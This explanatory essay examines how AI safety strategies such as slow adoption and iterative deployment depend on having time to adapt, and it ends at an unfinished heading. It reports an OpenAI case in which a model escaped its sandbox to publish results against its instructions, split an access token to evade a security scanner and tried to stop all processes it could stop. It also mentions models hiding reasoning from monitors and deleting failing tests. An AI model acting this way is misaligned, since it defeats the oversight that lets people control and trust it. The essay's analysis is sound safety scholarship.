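# Will there be time to adapt? How AI safety strategies depend on it

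## What it means to have time to adapt

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of that harm would come from people who misuse AI systems, and some from systems that pursue aims their developers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed many strategies against both. One is to release AI models in small steps and fix what goes wrong at each step. Another relies on a limited disaster to prompt legislators to act, and a third gives defenders a new system some months before attackers can get it. Most of these strategies assume that people will notice problems early enough, and that AI will improve slowly enough, for them to respond.

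Much of the disagreement over strategy is about whether that assumption holds. Leaving most of the work to courts and regulators is reasonable for someone who expects society to absorb AI over decades, but not for someone who expects only weeks between the first clear sign of danger and a catastrophe, even if the two agree entirely on the dangers.

### The window and the response

The *adaptation window* is the time between the first usable evidence of a danger and the last point at which a response can still prevent the harm. Usable evidence is something a person could act on, such as a test result or an incident, not a general worry. The window can close well before anyone gets hurt. For example, when a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can take them back, so for some dangers the window closes on the day of release.

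*Response time* is the time people need to detect a problem, understand it, agree on a remedy and carry it out. Suppose a new model can break into hospital networks with little human help. Testers or victims have to notice this. Engineers have to work out how the attacks succeed and which systems are exposed. The developer, the hospitals and perhaps a government then have to agree on what to do and who pays. Finally, someone has to patch many thousands of machines.

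*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar process as a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, assess the possible responses, then implement them and measure the effect. Agreement is worth treating as a separate step because it can take a long time. The paper gives the example of smoking, where societies took decades to put countermeasures in place after people widely understood the harm. According to the paper, harms from AI are also likely to be harder to detect, since AI often contributes to them indirectly and alongside other causes.

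A strategy works only if its response time is shorter than the window:

detect + understand + agree + carry out < adaptation window

The window opens when the evidence becomes available, even if nobody has looked at it yet, so the time taken to detect a problem uses up part of the window. A developer that tests for an ability every three months can lose almost three months before the response begins. The parts can overlap, and preparation can shorten any of them. For example, a hospital that has rehearsed its patching plan needs less time to respond. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because a remedy can arrive on time and still fail.

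In monetary and fiscal policy, economists distinguish the time a government needs to recognise a shock and decide on a response from the time the response takes to affect the economy. If the effect takes 20 months, the policy has to suit the economy as it will be in 20 months, and a measure that seemed sensible can do harm if the forecast was wrong. A safeguard for AI likewise has to suit the models that exist when it takes effect, which may be much more capable than the ones that prompted it.

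AI tools may also speed up the response, but unevenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that faster technological change has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have decided how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. Software can speed up testing and diagnosis, but human deliberation and official timetables are much harder to shorten. A response might take twelve months, with eight spent detecting and understanding the problem and four spent agreeing on a remedy and carrying it out. AI tools that made detection and diagnosis four times as fast would cut the total to six months, but even faster tools for those steps would still leave it above four.

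### Three intervals that people confuse

Discussions of how much time there is often mix up three different intervals.

One interval for adapting lies inside a company, between one model and the next. It matters most for misalignment, because a developer may use a model internally, before or without releasing it, to help build its successor, and an undetected fault in the older model may carry over into the newer one. Only the developer's staff, and any outsiders they let in, can respond during this interval. It may also be shrinking. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an assessment of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made the assessment and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice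 the rate, a step in capability that used to take six months takes three.

A different interval runs from when a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, gains a dangerous ability to when that ability becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*. The buffer is temporary because once some model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. According to Toner, an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip just a couple of years later. Toner's argument covers misuse by people, and Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against machines more capable than humans. The buffer does not give a developer extra time to find misalignment in the frontier model, because that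 model already has the ability when the buffer begins.

People also speak of the time between public alarm and binding rules. Most of this interval is response time, since it is spent agreeing on a response and carrying it out. A law that takes effect eighteen months after the alarm helps only if irreversible harm was more than eighteen months away. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can already alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. If so, rules can come too late even when the public is alarmed early.

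In the hospital example, the developer might have three months before its next model, and the hospitals might have a year before attackers can download an equivalent model, while the legislature needs two years to respond. The claim that "there is a year to respond" would then be true for the hospitals but wouldn't help the developer or the legislature.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

Arguments about the window often depend on the shape of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that anyone could check against economic statistics. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

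Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history. At growth of 3% a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100%. Christiano's alternative is a sudden jump, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Weaker AI systems would have changed rather little before the jump, and people would have had no years of unusual change to learn from. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes fast takeoff as taking days or even hours, with an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 happening every day.

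Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why a gradual takeoff might be comforting. People would see that something enormous was under way before the situation became desperate. They could test systems slightly below human level and involve governments, and they would not need to get everything right beforehand. Christiano was more guarded than this may suggest. He warned that the process would take only a few years and that people could easily fail without preparation.

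Continuity and speed are separate properties. Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the one before, and fast if little calendar time passes between them. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* distinguishes the two, and *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", because readers will take "slow" to mean there will be more time. Davidson argues in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that even without a single discontinuity, it could take less than a year to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. A feedback loop could make progress that fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a scenario in which AI does 1% of the work of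 creating the next AI, then 2%, 5%, 50% and eventually all of it, with each increase hastening the next. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the advanced form of this loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning economic figures might give. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces about 1% of what humans do. If human output stays constant, the economy then grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years. With ordinary growth in human output added, the economy more than doubles over the first four years, so the case meets Christiano's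 definition of a slow takeoff. Yet the statistics look normal in the first year, and AI accounts for three quarters of all output by the end of the fifth.

Economic output may also be a late indicator. Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact, which depends on how widely people deploy the systems and on bottlenecks elsewhere. A model that a company uses only internally could become dangerous while economic growth barely changes.

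### How far AI moves during a response

METR's usual measure of progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's older estimate was a doubling every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update for 2026, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, which works out at a doubling every 3.6 months. The growth during a response follows from a short formula:

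growth factor = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a response takes 12 months. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, it goes through 1.7 doublings in that time and grows by a factor of 3.3. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it goes through 3.3 doublings and grows by a factor of 10. A response designed for models that can handle two-hour tasks would then take effect when models can handle tasks of six to seven hours in the slower case and about 20 hours in the faster one. To keep the growth to a factor of 3.3 in the faster case, people would have to finish the response in about six months.

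The danger a model poses need not grow in proportion to its time horizon. Some dangers depend on a threshold, so a model that can't quite complete an attack does little harm, but a slightly better one does a great deal. Others may have little to do with software tasks, which make up most of METR's tests. The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

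The measure is also imprecise. METR (2026) reports that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Between June and October, the horizon in OpenAI's data also grew far more slowly than the extrapolated ones. If Naam is right, a twelve-month response would fall less far behind in practical work than the factor of 10 suggests, but it would still be too slow for a danger that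 would arise after only a small further gain in ability.

### Long, short and very short windows

Three test cases cover most of the range in dispute. The growth factors below use the same formula.

| Test case | Length of window | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long window | two years or more | 11 times or more | 100 times or more |
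| Short window | about six months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Very short window | under six weeks | under 1.15 times | about 1.3 times at most |

With a long window, a response can in principle include new legislation, though the history of smoking is a reason not to count on it. In a short window, companies and agencies mostly have to rely on powers they already have, such as delaying a release or ordering an urgent repair. A very short window can close before officials hold a single meeting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials were trying to hurry, but the key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the Food and Drug Administration to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If a response has to happen within six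 weeks, the people involved probably need to agree on most of it in advance.

At either measured rate, the time horizon grows by less than a third in six weeks, so steady progress alone does not create a six-week window. The window could be that short if AI systems doing AI research made progress much faster, or if a small gain pushed a model past a dangerous threshold. It could also be that short at today's pace if the evidence had existed for months but nobody had run the test that would have found it.

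## Slow adoption: the view that society has decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades. That would give most institutions much longer to respond than the two years of the long window. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, that it will spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that governments need no drastic measures to manage it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply a minor effect. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and they leave out military AI.

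### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often group together as AI progress. Methods are techniques such as large language models. Applications are the products that companies build with them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of use through society. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give programming as an example, with a language model as the method and an AI code editor as the application. The early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and much later, software might become extremely personalised.

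Narayanan and Kapoor see a speed limit at each stage. Methods improve more slowly because computing power is expensive and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, a habit that kept neural networks on the margins for decades. But they put little weight on this limit. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model doesn't refute their view.

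Applications take longer because many have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but that loop took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also unwritten, so an AI product may have to learn it separately in each sector, or even each firm.

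Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits, workflows and sometimes laws. The main historical evidence is electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers, which took a lot of experimenting across industries.

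This history is better evidence about benefits than about harms, because a new machine can injure someone on its first day of use, decades before it raises productivity.

### Uses where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do the most damage. In earlier work, they listed about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test because developers can't easily foresee every condition in which the models will be used. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,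 a treatment for sepsis, so the tests included information that would come too late to be useful in practice.

Regulators add to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in highly consequential tasks, even where no regulation impeded it. They called the adoption rate of new applications a key number to watch.

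Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on slow adoption as a defence against misalignment. An organisation will want to see a system handle less important decisions well before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. But a system might behave well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and they expect developers to work on it throughout development and deployment, using AI to help detect it.

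### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the record of similar accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. Existing estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

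Their main recommendation is resilience, which means acting before a shock to reduce the damage it does. This includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open-weight ones. They argue that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. If many products relied on a few permitted models, a single flaw could also expose all of them, as happened when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also argue that governments lose legitimacy when they restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

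Narayanan does not rule out restriction. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra asked what should happen if a trial showed that AI could guide high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred to control the materials, but he accepted that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

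Some of these policies would be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open model releases but admit that these releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. However, a change of course would affect only future releases of open-weight models. Slow adoption also delays defences. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt AI for diagnosis may need just as long to adopt it for network security, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want incentives for defenders to use AI.

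### The evidence of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view as AI has improved, but they now state its limits more openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change will still determine how fast society changes. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to shorten them.

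The adoption figures in the 2025 essay come from an August 2024 survey, when 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers reached 20% of adults within three years of going on sale, but they cost far more than a chatbot and their owners may have used them for more hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that by some measures generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. The survey is more than two years old, and the models people used then were much weaker.

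Programming has changed much faster. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan recalled that a year earlier many people had expected an explosion of software once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies and teams have since reached that point. According to Narayanan, they still need human engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. This supports the claim that adoption does not automatically lead to impact. But it also shows that adoption doesn't take decades in every sector, since programmers took up a new way of working in about a year. Programming is probably one of the easiest cases, because programmers can test code easily and undo most mistakes.

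### Why a benchmark score is not adoption

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this tells us very little about whether it can practise law. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and is much harder to score, because there is no single right answer. They think the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

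The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in October 2025, partly meets this criticism. It gives AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) real freelance projects that people were paid to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, more than 16 times as high.

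Suppose a client tries an agent first, checks the result and hires a human if the agent has failed. This saves money if the agent and the check together cost less than the human's fee multiplied by the agent's success rate. For a $1,000 project, that limit was $25 at a success rate of 2.5%, and it is now $413 at 41.3%. By this rough calculation, trying the agent first would rarely have saved money in 2025, but it may now do so for many projects.

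The index still does not measure how many clients do this. They would have to learn to write suitable instructions, decide whether to share confidential material and settle who is responsible for mistakes. The calculation also holds only if the check catches every failure and a failure does no harm beyond the wasted attempt, which might be roughly true of an advertisement but not of a medical diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem the "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system may be able to do a task without doing it dependably. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they and their coauthors have since proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore weakens the argument that AI can't do real work, but it is weaker evidence of how soon organisations will hand that work over.

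### The objection from inside the AI companies

An AI company can use a new model in its own research at once, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it, and the companies already do this on a large scale. Anthropic claimed in May that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). OpenAI claims that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

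Cotra argues against Narayanan that companies might use AI almost entirely to build better AI. The outside world would then notice little for a few years before meeting a system far more capable than anything it had prepared for. Cotra adds that the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, determine when AI will have taken over the last job, but the first catastrophe could come much earlier, from someone whom neither regulation nor customers hold back.

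Narayanan replied that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. But he said he would count it as very strong evidence for Cotra's view if companies began to defer to AI across broad areas, for example by letting it lead teams or move large sums of money. He supports transparency rules that would let outsiders see whether companies are doing this.

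In his note of September 2026, Narayanan adds that he expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and humans to keep the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it also lets people exercise control. Tests of agents on open-ended research give his prediction some support. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors clearly rejected both results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that the best attempts by recent models achieved only 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had invented.

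Both tests are small. Narayanan, who coauthored one of them with Kirgis and colleagues, doesn't base his case on them, since agents may soon overcome the weaknesses seen in the tests. He concedes that "full" recursive self-improvement could break the balance that keeps humans in control, and he suggests that regulators target this closed loop rather than the amount of computing power a company uses.

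This concession is important because the 2025 essay placed most of the risk in deployment. Slow deployment gives society more time to adapt to harms that require many people to use AI, such as mass job losses or accidents in hospitals. It does much less against a misaligned model that a developer uses internally, because the developer is then the only adopter that matters and it adopts the model immediately.

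### Two years, six months, six weeks

The strategy needs several years at least, and decades if institutions are to change as thoroughly as factories did. In a long window of two years, regulators could investigate the first accidents in their sectors and tighten existing rules, but they would rarely have time to redesign an institution. Hospitals and airlines would be in a fairly good position, because slow approval keeps unproven systems out while people learn about them.

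If society has only six months to adapt, learning sector by sector fails first, but individuals can still change their behaviour. *Always Account for Adaptation*, a blog essay, describes a supermarket in Helsinki in early March 2020, where the bean shelf was full and hardly anyone seemed worried about COVID-19. A week later the shelf was empty, and most societies then responded, though late and clumsily. The essay predicts that people will react similarly to AI, for instance by no longer trusting videos from unknown sources. It also warns that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in a few hands and very sudden.

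A very short window of under six weeks would probably involve all three of those conditions, and it is the kind of discontinuity that Narayanan excludes from the framework. Only defences already in place would help, such as secure networks and points in the research process where a human has to approve the next step. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to track progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of such a change. A warning only six weeks ahead would come too late to start building resilience.

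## Iterative deployment: learning from each released model

Under *iterative deployment*, the developer tries to control the timing, which slow adoption leaves to the hospitals, firms and regulators that take up AI. The developer releases models in small steps of capability and uses what it learns from each one to make the next safer. The public can get used to each step before a more powerful model arrives. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has explained this strategy in documents dating back to 2019.

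### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model because of concerns about "malicious applications". As an experiment in responsible disclosure, it instead released a version with 8% as many parameters. It released versions with 23% in May and 50% in August, then the full model in November.

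OpenAI used these nine months to study how people might misuse the model. In August 2019, it reported that researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's news articles were credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI also found that available software for detecting such text was only about 90% to 95% accurate. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine articles. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this. It could not have waited indefinitely, because more than five other groups had already replicated GPT-2 and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

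OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) turned this practice into a general strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It wanted a "tight feedback loop" because most expert predictions had been wrong, and it hoped to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". But it said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. It expected the last stages of the transition to be fast, and thought developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

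In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI tied the strategy to a view of how AI develops. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single, discontinuous moment. Developers could practise for such a moment, it wrote, only by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps safety.

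Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 release and objected to this account. He said that the company had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of the caution depended on AGI arriving suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The record mostly supports him. OpenAI's August 2019 report gives the risk of misuse as the reason for the staged release and does not mention AGI. However, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted "staged release" only in May 2019, revising its initial decision to withhold the model, so the company may not have planned the later steps from the start.

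Brundage was more worried that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, it may come to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it holds a model back. Gathering that much evidence would use up part of the adaptation window. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz points out that nobody knew in 2019 what the full GPT-2 would do, and that releasing it in stages let OpenAI find out while it could still stop. He supports iterative deployment only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

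### One turn of the loop

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The developer releases the assistant, and users notice the deletions. The developer then builds a test for this behavior and develops a fix, which the next model has from the start. Each step depends on a condition that may not hold for more dangerous failures.

Releasing a model is reasonable only if its first failures will be small enough to recover from. It also helps if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible with open weights. Even a model that passed its tests can become more dangerous after release, because users may find a new technique that makes it much more capable. For models too risky to release widely, OpenAI suggested in 2025 that it might restrict access to trusted users, or release only tools the models have developed. The company would still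 learn something from this, but the public would learn much less.

The developer then has to see the failures. Programmers will probably notice missing tests, and a large user base will find failures that a company's own testers miss. Users are less likely to notice harms that build up slowly. Criminals who discover a useful ability also have a reason to keep quiet about it, and a misaligned model might behave well whenever it appeared to be under observation.

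Building a test and a fix relies on the test resembling real use and on the fix removing the cause of the problem, but training might only teach the model to pass the test. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that rewarding models for good behaviour can work very well in the average case but can also be brittle, because it depends on how well training covered the situations the model will meet.

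Finally, the fix has to be ready before the developer trains the next model, and that model has to be similar enough for the fix to work on it too. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's models would differ so little. OpenAI described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

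### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind relies on a similar but more precisely defined view of progress, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general AI capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data, without "large discontinuous 'jumps'" relative to those inputs. They explicitly make no such assumption about "the rate of AI progress with respect to calendar time".

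Their approach can tolerate some surprises. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and surprises should be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort. A sudden gain should also affect only a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit the harm it can do.

They argue partly from the history of technology, where large jumps are rare in fields that many people are working hard to improve. Such work usually divides into many smaller problems. If progress depends on solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternative routes to the same goal, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a single breakthrough changes it less.

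AI benchmarks give more direct evidence. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Another study predicted combined scores after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is a large error for safety purposes, since it could be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds.

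Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. But most reported jumps are below 50 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few from guessing to more than 90% correct. Some apparent jumps result from how a task is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If its reliability at each step rises from 80% to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 60%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is only somewhat reassuring, because people often care about the whole task. The victims of a cyberattack, for example, care whether the attack succeeds, not how gradually the model improved at each step.

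They also consider why future AI might be different. They find arguments about thresholds most convincing. For example, a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. But they expect the effect to be small, because other technologies have thresholds too and still rarely progress in jumps.

This is fairly good evidence that capabilities will not leap ahead while the inputs grow slowly. But continuous progress can still be fast, and research effort would grow rapidly under recursive self-improvement. Shah and colleagues accept this and conclude that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work as well. Continuous progress therefore helps a developer plan for the next few models but doesn't guarantee time to respond to them.

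### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a round of iterative deployment that took place almost entirely inside the company. OpenAI had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began to use the model under monitoring, it did things that pre-release tests had not caught.

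In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the competition's rules, which asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then published its result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

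In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password for software. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, which its program rejoined as it ran. Each action could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time was not enough.

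OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

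The episode is good evidence for starting with limited, monitored use. Using the model for real work exposed failures that the tests had missed, and the harm stayed small. OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on the new tests made it behave more safely in actual use.

But experience with earlier models had given false reassurance about the sandbox, which failed once a model was persistent enough in looking for a way out. OpenAI also couldn't undo the publication. It closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was harmless, but a technique for attacking computers could have spread just as fast.

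It was also unusually easy to understand how the model evaded the scanner, because the model explained what it was doing to the user and in its written reasoning. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. The models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. Similar failures may therefore take longer to detect in future. OpenAI did not say how long it paused access, so outsiders cannot compare its response time with the time available.

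### MIRI's criticism and a reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In March 2025 it published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* in a series that gives individual authors' views rather than the institute's.

The response calls OpenAI's use of "continuous" confusing. In AI forecasting, the word usually means that progress follows the trend people would have extrapolated from past data. OpenAI expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it differ more from today's world than today's world differs from the 1500s. Predicting such a change would not make it safe. If OpenAI instead means "slow and gradual", its own forecast contradicts that.

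The author also objects to the way OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to continue, arguing that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, a developer should wait until it knows how to prevent that. The author compares OpenAI's language to advertisements in which the tobacco industry and Mobil stressed scientific doubt about their products' harms. OpenAI also hopes to use powerful AI to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), but the author points out that nobody knows whether an AI could solve that problem before it could cause a catastrophe. The author thinks the burden of proof about the plan's safety should fall on OpenAI, not its critics.

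The best reply comes from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, which responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Barak argues that if AI advances continuously, people have more than one chance to get AI safety right. AI systems would not turn "from cheerful assistants to world destroyers in a heartbeat", and people would see more and more accidents before any system had the intelligence, misaligned aims and unmonitored power to cause a catastrophe. He also criticises the opposing view for allowing almost no evidence from current models to change anyone's mind.

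OpenAI's long-running model fits Barak's prediction because it failed visibly and did little damage. His argument gives a good reason to expect warnings, but less reason to expect companies to act on them, because a company under commercial pressure can explain a failure away or patch only its most obvious symptom. It also doesn't meet the demand that OpenAI show in advance that its plan is safe. The number of chances also depends on how long it takes to learn from each one.

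### When the lessons arrive too late

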